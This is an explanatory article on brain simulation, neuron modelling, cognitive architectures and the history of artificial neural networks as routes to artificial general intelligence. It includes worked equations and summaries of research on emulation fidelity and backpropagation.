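# Brain simulation, cognitive architectures and evolutionary search as routes to artificial general intelligence

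## What are the routes from the brain to a general machine intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Engineers have come closest to it by training very large artificial neural networks, which borrow only a few ideas from biology. Several smaller research programmes start from the human brain instead, because it already does what an AGI would have to do. They differ in what they try to reproduce. Some reconstruct nervous systems on a computer, neuron by neuron. Some model a circuit that seems to repeat across the brain's outer layer, some write software with the same functional parts as a human mind, and some imitate the evolutionary search that produced the brain.

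### What AGI means, and why the brain counts as proof

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can work with general knowledge wherever a human would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to score a machine on each against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would score only what the machine accomplishes, so a trained network, a copied brain and an evolved program could all qualify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A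 Definition of AGI*, set a similar standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult, and leave out movement and touch.

Some researchers object to the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way", so a definition of general intelligence based on it contradicts itself. This objection has some force against the label but little against the goal, which is to match the range of things people can learn to do, however uneven that range is.

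Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that there are vastly many possible designs for a human-level machine and very few of them would work, so it makes sense to study the human brain, "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible".

The brain shows that some physical arrangement produces general intelligence. To conclude that a computer could produce it takes a further argument, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, lay out in three steps before rejecting it:

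1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its state changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics a closed system evolves under the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, t is time and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, a quantum computer could follow this evolution to any precision.

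Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that the simulation would need H and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Even an exact simulation, they argue, would trace only one course of one brain's life and would not model the open-ended world around it.

The last point matters little for AGI, because a person is also one brain on one course and is still generally intelligent. The measurement problem is real, but it rules out only a particle-by-particle copy. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they accept that a computer could run the dynamics if someone knew them. Their deeper claim is that no coarser model of a mind can be adequate either. Every programme in this field assumes that some coarser model can be adequate, though they differ on how coarse it can be. The success of large trained networks,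 which contain no model of anyone's brain, suggests that AGI does not require a complete physical description of one.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of AI research. Findings in psychology and linguistics suggest that many abstract concepts, perhaps all, rest on models of the body. If so, humans are proof only that a brain in a body can have general intelligence, and a model of the brain alone might not be enough. Some projects therefore aim for embodiment, connecting the brain model to a real or simulated body that senses and acts.

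### Neurons, spikes, synapses, cortex and connectomes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It gathers input along branching fibres and sends output along one long fibre, the axon. Ion channels, which are protein pores in its membrane, shape its electrical behaviour by letting charged atoms through. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a long survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives neuron counts of about 86 billion for a human, 70 million for a mouse, 140,000 for an adult fruit fly and 300 for the worm *C. elegans*.

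Most neurons signal to others with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron fires a spike when its input pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. In the simplest models, the cell adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and fires if the total is large enough. But in principle every real neuron is unique because its set of ion channels is unique, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, and modellers have to hope that neurons fall into a manageable number of types.

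A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Activity can cause lasting changes in a synapse's strength. This is called plasticity, and it is the basis of learning. Other chemicals act more widely and change how whole groups of neurons respond, which is called neuromodulation.

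The cortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and perception, planning and language depend on it. Some neuroscientists think it consists largely of one repeated unit, the cortical column, which is a vertical group of neurons running through the layers.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The fibres and synapses are too small for ordinary light microscopes, so the most successful method images the tissue with electrons instead (Jain and Lichtman, 2026, *From Pixels to Minds*). Researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice and trace each fibre from picture to picture. The resulting wiring diagram contains very little information about which chemicals each synapse uses or which ion channels each cell has, and a modeller needs both to simulate the network.

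### What each programme keeps

Any attempt to copy the brain has to leave something out, and the programmes differ mainly in what they leave out. Three levels of explanation help to sort them. Marr (1982) held in *Vision* that understanding an information-processing system takes all three. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the system represents its data. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

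Marr's example was an early step in vision. The formula ∇²G ∗ I describes blurring an image I and then measuring how the slope of its brightness changes, which picks out edges. Marr thought that a patch of retina does roughly this, and Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip that does it too. On Marr's account, the retina and the chip perform the same computation. A designer could still choose between procedures for it, such as subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one, which gives nearly the same answer.

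Some projects reproduce nervous systems at the implementation level, neuron by neuron. OpenWorm, for example, set out to model the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring, ion channels and body mechanics, and the Blue Brain Project applied a similar idea to pieces of rodent cortex. This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the algorithm. If the parts and connections are right, the simulation should carry out the same procedure. However, it requires an enormous amount of biological data.

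In the cortical-column approach, researchers leave out most of the brain's chemistry and try to work out the procedure that a column runs, so that programmers can write it directly. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the company Numenta, is one example. The approach depends largely on the cortex repeating one algorithm, in which case a short program copied many times might get much of the way to general intelligence.

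Cognitive architectures also work at the algorithmic level, but on the scale of the whole mind. Soar, begun in the early 1980s, has separate memories and a fixed cycle for choosing the next step, and nothing in it corresponds to a neuron. Evidence for such designs came from psychology. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, note that the early work chose between rival models using only human behavioural data, which makes it hard to distinguish different mechanisms that produce similar behaviour.

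Evolutionary search does not copy any part of the brain. In Avida, a software world for studying evolution, small self-copying programs mutate and compete for processor time. The researcher designs the conditions of selection, and the search finds both the algorithm and its physical form. Marr's levels describe a finished system, so they apply only to what the search produces.

Hassabis and colleagues use the same scheme to explain their approach to AI, which borrows from the computational and algorithmic levels and treats the implementation as less relevant. They contrast this approach with Blue Brain. Marr, however, thought that the choice of algorithm depended partly on the hardware, although the computation was fairly independent of the levels below it. A procedure that suits billions of slow cells working in parallel may run poorly on a computer chip, and a model that omits the chemistry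 may lack something the procedure relies on.

### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* follows a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the system it models, given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation does this by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

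Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different internal states could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

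A simulation might be enough for someone who only wants an AGI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Emulation also offers a reason to expect the right behaviour in untested situations.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a lower limit, the "minimal brain emulation", and would call any model below it a simulation. The table shows their requirements between the two ends of their scale. A point neuron is a neuron model without spatial shape, while a compartment model divides the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage.

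| Property | Simulation end | Minimal brain emulation | Most complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | Nearly all in the brain | Nearly the whole body |
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Accurate connectome, down to synapses | The same |
| Cell types | One | Several distinct types | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Neuron model | Artificial network units | Point neurons or better | Compartment models |
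| Timing | None, or only before and after | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | None | No requirement | Full, with growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | No requirement | Interacting systems with feedback |

"Nearly all" means at least 90% of the neurons in the full text and 95% in the web summary. The two rows without a requirement matter more for AGI. A model whose synapses never change could meet the minimum and count as an emulation, but it couldn't learn anything lasting, and learning is part of what AGI means. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons, who led the survey, uses a stricter working definition that adds plasticity, neuromodulation, compartment models and a virtual body.

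Meeting the minimum also doesn't guarantee a good model. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or how closely the model's predictions match the living original, as a separate quantity. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, doubt that one number can capture it, because people will care about different aspects of the match.

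### Four tests of the evidence

The claims made for brain-derived models rest on four kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse.

**Predicting recorded activity.** Researchers record many neurons in a living animal, hold back part of the recording and check whether the model can predict it. ZAPBench, a benchmark of this kind, covers more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. One weakness of the test is that a program can compete without representing the brain's wiring. The first methods tried on ZAPBench included general forecasting models and video predictors. The recordings are also too coarse to follow individual spikes, because calcium imaging, the usual method at this scale, typically takes between 1 and 30 readings a second.

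**Predicting the effect of perturbations.** A perturbation switches chosen neurons on or off, often with light, to find out what they cause. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both. A recording of A and B is consistent with both explanations, but silencing A will quiet B only if A drives it. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters and that the field needs causal data from perturbations.

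A brain model should reproduce behaviour better than a control model does, because a simulated animal may walk for reasons other than its brain model. NeuroMechFly, a detailed virtual fly body, walks and grooms using biologically inspired control methods, without a reconstructed fly brain. The control, such as a network with its connections shuffled at random, should have the same body and training as the brain model. If the control walks just as well, the walking is no evidence for the wiring.

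**Performing varied tasks.** This is the only one of these tests that bears directly on AGI, and its results depend on who picks the tasks. "Performance on a task set is only as general as the task set", according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), and the party making the claim usually chooses the tasks. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for hidden tasks, varied formats and outside auditors. Their caution is reasonable, since an OpenAI audit cited by Landgrebe and Smith found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently.

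A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A model that forecasts activity well may rely on correlations that break when someone silences a neuron. A model that correctly predicts the effects of silencing may still not produce sensible behaviour, because it has no body or lacks the neuromodulators that shift a hungry animal from exploring to feeding. A trained controller can crawl exactly like a worm but have no parts that correspond to the worm's neurons, so it makes no predictions about them to check. Large language models perform many different tasks, but the tests on neurons don't apply to them.

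Programmes that copy nervous systems can succeed without producing general intelligence. A flawless emulation of a worm would match the worm's neural recordings, responses to perturbation and crawling, but it would be no more generally intelligent than the worm. Until researchers can copy an animal that handles varied tasks, their results will be evidence about the method, and the claim that it can lead to AGI will remain an extrapolation. A cognitive architecture can attempt varied tasks as soon as it runs, though success at them would not show that its parts resemble those of a human mind.

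## How much of a real neuron must a model keep?

Zanichelli and colleagues would let a minimal brain emulation use point neurons, which have no spatial shape. Other researchers want to keep the cell's branches, its ion channels or even the chemical state of its proteins. Researchers must measure each added detail in a brain, and a computer must calculate it at every step of the simulation.

### From ion currents to a simple threshold

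In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a spike arises in the giant axon of the squid. They described the membrane as an electrical circuit, and Kramer, in *Hodgkin Huxley Cheat Sheet*, writes their main equation as

C dV/dt = I(t) − g_K n⁴(V − V_K) − g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) − g_L(V − V_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, and C, the capacitance, sets how much charge it takes to change that voltage. I(t) is the current entering from outside, for instance through an electrode. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a constant leak. Each is a conductance, meaning how easily the ions pass, multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current would stop. That voltage is about −77 millivolts (mV) for potassium and +60 mV for sodium, so the sodium current pushes V up and the potassium current pulls it down.

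The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available. Each moves towards a target that depends on the voltage V, for example dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n)/τ_n(V), where τ_n sets the speed. Spikes occur because m responds faster than h and n. A small rise in V raises m, which lets sodium in and raises V further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium out, so V drops back.

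The powers come from the recordings, in which both currents switched on after a delay but switched off without one. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, Hodgkin and Huxley supposed that several charged particles in the membrane all had to shift before ions could pass, while the return of a single particle was enough to stop the flow. If each of four particles is in place half the time, all four are in place 0.5⁴ of the time, so the potassium conductance is about 6% of its maximum.

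Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what the particles in their equations were. Their five 1952 papers never mention ion channels, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, yet the equations accurately reproduced the spike and its travel along the axon. This is a good precedent for leaving out the molecular level. The equations worked partly because Hodgkin and Huxley had measured the currents, which nobody can do for every neuron in a brain.

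Their equation gives a patch of membrane one voltage. In a cortical neuron, the voltage far out on a dendrite, one of the branches that receive input, can differ greatly from the voltage at the cell body. Wilfrid Rall developed the standard treatment of these differences from 1959 onwards. A compartment model divides the cell into many short pieces and gives each its own membrane equation, with an extra term for current from neighbouring pieces. This produces thousands of linked equations per cell. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, cite a detailed model of part of the rat cortex that takes about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity on clusters with 120 processors.

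Eugene Izhikevich went the other way and kept only two variables. In the form that NESTML's *izhikevich_neuron* documents, with V in millivolts and time in milliseconds, they follow

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − U + I

dU/dt = a(bV − U)

Once V is high enough, the squared term outgrows the others and V shoots upwards. When V reaches a cutoff, the program resets it to c and adds d to U, a recovery variable that holds the voltage down for a while. The equations contain no terms for ions, but different values of a, b, c and d give different firing patterns. With a high reset voltage and a small jump in U, for instance, the cell can fire again at once and produces bursts. Izhikevich, in *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, says that a model of this type can match the spiking and bursting of all known types of cell in the neocortex and thalamus. It also takes so little computation that a desktop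 PC can run tens of thousands of these neurons in real time, according to the model archive ModelDB.

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) model, which goes back to Louis Lapicque in 1907, is simpler still:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

The first term on the right represents the leak of ions through a real membrane, which pulls V back towards rest. The term RI, the input current times the membrane's resistance, drives V away from rest. The time constant τ sets how fast the effect of past input fades. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets V and holds it there for a short refractory period. The *Introduction* chapter of the textbook Neuronal Dynamics notes that models of this family do not describe the shape of the spike.

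Take a LIF neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), a threshold 15 mV above rest, a reset to rest, a refractory period of 2 ms and a steady drive of 20 mV. Measured from rest, its voltage after a reset is

v(t) = 20(1 − e^(−t/20))

The voltage reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, which happens at t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms. Adding the refractory period gives one spike every 29.7 ms, about 34 a second. With a drive of 30 mV, the interval shrinks to 2 + 20 ln 2, or about 15.9 ms, and the neuron fires about 63 times a second. With a drive of 14 mV, the voltage never reaches the threshold, so the neuron does not fire.

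That is nearly all a LIF neuron can do. It has only one voltage, so where an input arrives on the cell makes no difference. Modellers accept this limitation so they can simulate large networks, as in the LIF model of an entire fruit fly brain.

### How large a network does it take to imitate one neuron?

To measure what the simple models lose, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial neural networks to imitate neuron models of different complexity and compared how large each network had to be. Each unit of such a network, called an artificial neuron, outputs a simple function of a weighted sum of its inputs.

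Their most demanding target was a compartment model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex. Etay Hay and colleagues had built it in 2011 from a cell in layer 5 of the rat cortex, with 12 ion channels in every piece of dendrite. Beniaguev and colleagues fed this model random input spikes, up to the equivalent of 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. For every millisecond, the network received the recent input spikes and had to predict whether the cell fired and the voltage at its cell body. They then tested the network on simulated runs that it had not trained on.

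| Neuron model to imitate | Network that gave a good fit | Accuracy of spike prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| LIF neuron with 100 synapses | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Full pyramidal cell | Seven layers with 128 channels each | 0.991 |

AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC figures make the network seem more accurate than it is, because the pyramidal cell fired only about once a second and almost every millisecond was silent. Beniaguev and colleagues turned the scores into spikes using a cutoff that wrongly marked 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. That is about two false spikes for each real one, though a prediction that is one millisecond off also counts as false. The network's voltage prediction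 explained 94.6% of the variance.

The NMDA receptors account for most of the difference in size. These channels at excitatory synapses pass current only if the transmitter arrives while the local voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. Without the NMDA receptors, the model still had calcium channels in its uppermost branches, but input there had almost no influence on the network's prediction. NMDA receptors are not the only source of complexity, because a single hidden unit, which was enough for the LIF neuron, still could not imitate the cell without them.

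The researchers also modelled one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses, which a network with four hidden units could imitate. One hidden unit responded best when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A LIF neuron with nine equally strong synapses gives the same response whatever the order, so replacing the cell with a LIF neuron would lose a computation that a single branch can perform.

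The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers for the full cell. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University research centre where the three worked, modelling one cortical neuron took around 600 to 900 artificial ones. The result does not support multiplying this number by the brain's 86 billion neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because their training may have missed a smaller network that does as well. The inputs were random, so the experiment shows what the cell model can do, but not how much of that a living brain uses. The target was also a model, with the ion channels and synapses that Hay's team and Beniaguev's chose to include.

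Later work suggests that human neurons are more complex still. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares models of one human and one rat cell from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. The human cell was harder to imitate at every network depth tried. The proposed explanation is that human cells have larger and more intricate dendritic trees and that their NMDA currents respond more steeply to voltage. Two cells are a small sample, but if the difference is general, rodent data will understate how much a model of the human cortex must include.

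If a neuron is hard to imitate, that is only indirect evidence that its complexity is useful. Moldwin and Segev (2020) studied learning instead. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, they applied the learning rule of the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, to a detailed model of a layer 5 cell, which learned to sort up to 2,000 input patterns into two classes. This shows that a realistic model cell can do a perceptron's job, but not that dendrites add anything, because perceptrons can do the same task.

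For someone building an emulation, the most practical result may be speed. The trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model it imitated, so a modeller could keep much of what dendrites do without simulating every piece of them. But the network was trained on a cell with one fixed set of channels. If a drug or a neuromodulator changes the channels, the network will still imitate the original cell unless its training covered the change.

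### Different parameters, same activity

Modellers rarely know a neuron's parameters, so they usually adjust them until the output matches a recording, and many settings can match. For example, a second LIF neuron could have a time constant of 40 ms instead of 20, and stronger input connections, so that the same input gives it a drive of 30 mV instead of 20. Its interval is 2 + 40 ln 2 ms, which is again 29.7 ms, because 40 ln 2 equals 20 ln 4. The two neurons can't be distinguished by recording their spikes under that input. But if an experimenter weakens the input by 30%, the first neuron gets 14 mV and falls silent, while the second gets 21 mV and fires about 19 times a second.

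Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed the extent of this in a realistic circuit. They studied the pyloric rhythm, a motor pattern produced by a small group of neurons in the lobster's stomatogastric nervous system, in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order. Their model had three neurons, each with eight membrane currents, connected by seven synapses. They tried five strengths for four of the synapses and six for the other three, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to practically fix the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated all 20,250,000 circuits formed by combining the resulting 135,000 sets of synapses with five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third.

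About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the range of the living animals. These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from the second neuron to the third had to be weak, as it is in the animal. Even among circuits whose rhythms matched a chosen example to within 10% on every feature, most synapse strengths varied over the full range.

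The result is partly encouraging for emulation, since a model may not need exactly the right value for every synapse. But only one circuit in 45 worked, so the values have to suit each other. A modeller who averages measurements from several animals can end up with a combination that none of them has and that doesn't produce the rhythm. A model fitted to a recording may also match it perfectly with the wrong parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues argue for perturbation data because of this problem. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic circuit, which can shift its timing in ways that reveal the strengths of the hidden connections.

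Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle whether real lobsters differ this much. The objection is fair, since the simulations show only which circuits could work. Prinz and colleagues did cite separate measurements in which the density of a single ion current in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. They also acknowledged that the living circuit has to keep working under many neuromodulators, which might rule out some of their solutions.

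Later models of this circuit have reproduced and refined the basic finding. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values among circuits with closely similar rhythms. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models with different parameters and similar output, and found the rhythm more sensitive to changes in the cells' own channels than to changes in synapses. This makes it harder to simulate a brain from its wiring, because a connectome maps the synapses but contains very little information about the channels.

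### The dispute over what to leave out

Which biological details a faithful emulation needs is a central, unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who report that expert opinion ranges from reconstructing the brain neuron by neuron to capturing the shapes of individual molecules. Bossard and colleagues argue that a model should keep the mechanisms that a particular scientific question requires, and that more detail is not always better. For example, a model that gets no single spike right may still reproduce the average activity of a brain region, while a very detailed model may get that average wrong. This rule is sensible for most of neuroscience but harder to apply to an emulation meant to think, because nobody knows which mechanisms general intelligence requires.

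Modellers can sometimes simplify gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically without a chemical transmitter, by treating the connected neurons as one cell. In the lobster circuit, gap junctions join one pacemaker neuron to two others, and Prinz and colleagues merged the three into one model cell. They had to give that cell two kinds of output synapse because the real neurons release different transmitters. The merged cell is good enough for modelling the normal rhythm, but it cannot show what happens when the three neurons stop firing in sync.

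Neuromodulation is harder to leave out. The same pyloric circuit produces many different patterns under different modulators, so a model with fixed parameters describes only one state of the animal. An emulation of a brain that sleeps, gets hungry and pays attention would need some way to move between states. Astrocytes, a type of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), may also affect signalling, but it is unclear how much a model loses without them.

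The hardest detail to measure is the molecular state of each synapse and ion channel. Cells make proteins more or less active by attaching phosphate groups to them, and a synapse's capacity to change can depend on its history over the past few hours. Some of this information may disappear when the animal dies, before anyone can image the brain. If behaviour depends on it, a model would need more than a perfect connectome with every protein labelled.

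Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle these questions. They propose collecting functional, structural and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to find out which details a good emulation of these animals needs. A useful way to measure whether a detail matters would be to build a model with and without it and compare how well the two versions predict the effects of perturbations that neither was fitted to. A detail that makes no difference in a worm could still matter in a human cortex.

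### Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its molecules

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose a way to supply many of the missing measurements and make the fitting problem easier. They would still infer parameters from activity, but would use the tissue's structure and molecules to narrow their possible values. A trained program would estimate the parameters from images of dead tissue, and a simulation would then use those estimates. They call the program a compiler, after the software that translates a programming language into machine instructions.

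The images would have to show more than wiring. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and chemical labels can mark particular proteins. The compiler would use these images to estimate the strength, speed and randomness of each synapse and the electrical properties of each part of the cell. It would output a range of likely values for each property, because synapses that look alike can behave differently.

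To train the compiler, researchers would need many pieces of tissue, each recorded alive under controlled perturbations and then imaged. Kording and colleagues estimate that it would need such paired data on hundreds of classes and states of synapses and cells to generalise usefully. Nobody has such a dataset yet. They argue that it is worth building because imaging has become much cheaper. By their rough figures, a dollar bought about a billion image points of expanded tissue in 2015 and about a hundred billion in 2024, while the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years. The recordings would be needed only to train the compiler on the components, after which it could work on any imaged tissue.

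The lobster simulations show why errors in the compiler's estimates would matter. If the compiler could only place each parameter somewhere in the range Prinz and colleagues tested, 98 circuits in 100 would fail to produce the rhythm. No one knows how precise the estimates must be in a larger circuit, or whether small errors cancel out or build up across billions of synapses. Kording and colleagues expect that modellers would have to readjust the result to match some large-scale recordings, such as average activity levels. This is still fitting, though with far fewer settings left to choose from.

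They also concede that an image cannot show which neuromodulators were acting at a given moment, and that the number of receptors at a synapse is not the same as its strength. For neuromodulators, their answer is to vary the conditions during the training recordings so that the compiler learns how parameters shift between states.

Kording and colleagues propose the retina as the first test, because experimenters can control the light that enters it, record the spikes that leave it and already know its cell types well. They write that if the method fails there, the programme fails. They suggest *C. elegans* as another test, to find out whether adding molecular labels to the known wiring improves predictions.

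## What do artificial neural networks take from the brain, and what have they achieved?

Hodgkin, Huxley and their successors wanted equations that behave like real cells. The artificial neuron has a more modest purpose and keeps little more than a weighted sum of inputs and a response that depends on that sum. Networks of these neurons have come closest to AGI, so they are the standard for judging the other programmes.

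### From logic to learning

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated each firing of a neuron as a statement that is true or false, because a neuron either fires or does not. Their model neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at once and no inhibitory synapse is active. A cell with two inputs computes "A and B" if it needs both to fire, and "A or B" if it needs only one.

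McCulloch and Pitts used such cells to explain an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one time step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The wiring never changes. They argued that a fixed network could reproduce the behaviour of one that learns, but they did not offer this as an explanation of learning.

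In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) objected that models of this kind needed more exact wiring and timing than a brain has. In the perceptron, light sensors connect at random to a layer of threshold units, which feed response units. When a stimulus produces a response, the active threshold units gain strength, so the same stimulus is more likely to produce that response again. Rosenblatt left out biological detail to study intelligent systems in general "without becoming too deeply enmeshed" in the conditions of particular organisms.

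The unit in use today computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each x is an input, each w is the weight of a connection, and b, the bias, acts as a threshold. The function f is a simple function of the total, z. It may be 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or a function that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The perceptron's weakness was that only its last connections learned, so the features it could detect depended on the random wiring below. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a way to train the hidden units in between. It uses gradient descent, which means finding out how a small change in each weight would alter the error and then moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

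1. Feed an input forwards through the layers to get the outputs y.
2. Measure the error against the desired outputs d, as E = ½Σ(y − d)².
3. Work out how E depends on each output unit's total input x. With the smooth curve above, ∂E/∂x = (y − d)y(1 − y). Multiplying this by the activity arriving on a connection gives ∂E/∂w for its weight.
4. For a hidden unit, multiply the ∂E/∂x of each unit it feeds by the weight between them and add up the results. This shows how E depends on the hidden unit's output, and step 3 then repeats one layer down.
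5. Change each weight by −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size.

For example, suppose an input of 1 feeds one hidden unit through a weight of 0, and the hidden unit feeds one output unit through a weight of 4. There are no biases, and the desired output is 0. The hidden unit outputs 0.5, so the output unit receives 2 and outputs 0.881. Its ∂E/∂x is 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.092, and the gradient for the upper weight is half of that, 0.046. The gradient for the lower weight is 0.092 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, which is also 0.092. With a step size of 1, the weights become 3.954 and −0.092, and the output falls to 0.868. Training repeats this process with many examples.

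One of the networks in the 1986 paper had to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical. No single input gives any evidence of this, but after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network could do it with two hidden units. Weights on opposite sides of the middle had become equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. Another network was trained on 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom in two families, and answered the other four correctly. One of its hidden units came to represent a person's generation, although generation was not part of the input.

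In 2012 a network called AlexNet began the current boom with its results on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers still train large models with backpropagation. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text as backpropagation adjusts its weights to make the right piece more probable. Most language models use the transformer, a network design whose calculations graphics chips can do in parallel.

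### What the artificial neuron leaves out

| Feature | Real neuron | Unit in a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Spikes | A number |
| Time | Inputs fade over milliseconds, and their order can matter | None within the unit |
| Cell types | Many, with different channels and transmitters | Usually one formula for a whole layer |
| Learning | Seems to rely on signals available at each synapse | Relies on errors sent back through the whole network |

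The first two omissions are usually justified by treating the number as a firing rate, but a rate doesn't capture the order in which spikes arrive. Leaving out cell types and dendrites also makes each unit much weaker than a real cell. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a deep network to imitate one pyramidal neuron. Engineers can compensate by using more units.

### Could a brain learn by backpropagation?

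Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains" in its current form. The main difficulty is that the correction to a weight depends on the strength of connections leading out of the hidden unit, such as the 4 in the worked example. To learn this way, a real neuron would need information about the strength of every synapse it makes on other cells. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) states that signals can travel back along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly. The cortex does have many return connections that could carry errors, but neuroscientists do not believe they mirror the forward ones exactly. Timing is another problem, because each layer has to wait for errors from the layers above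 it, while synapses in the brain seem to change in parallel.

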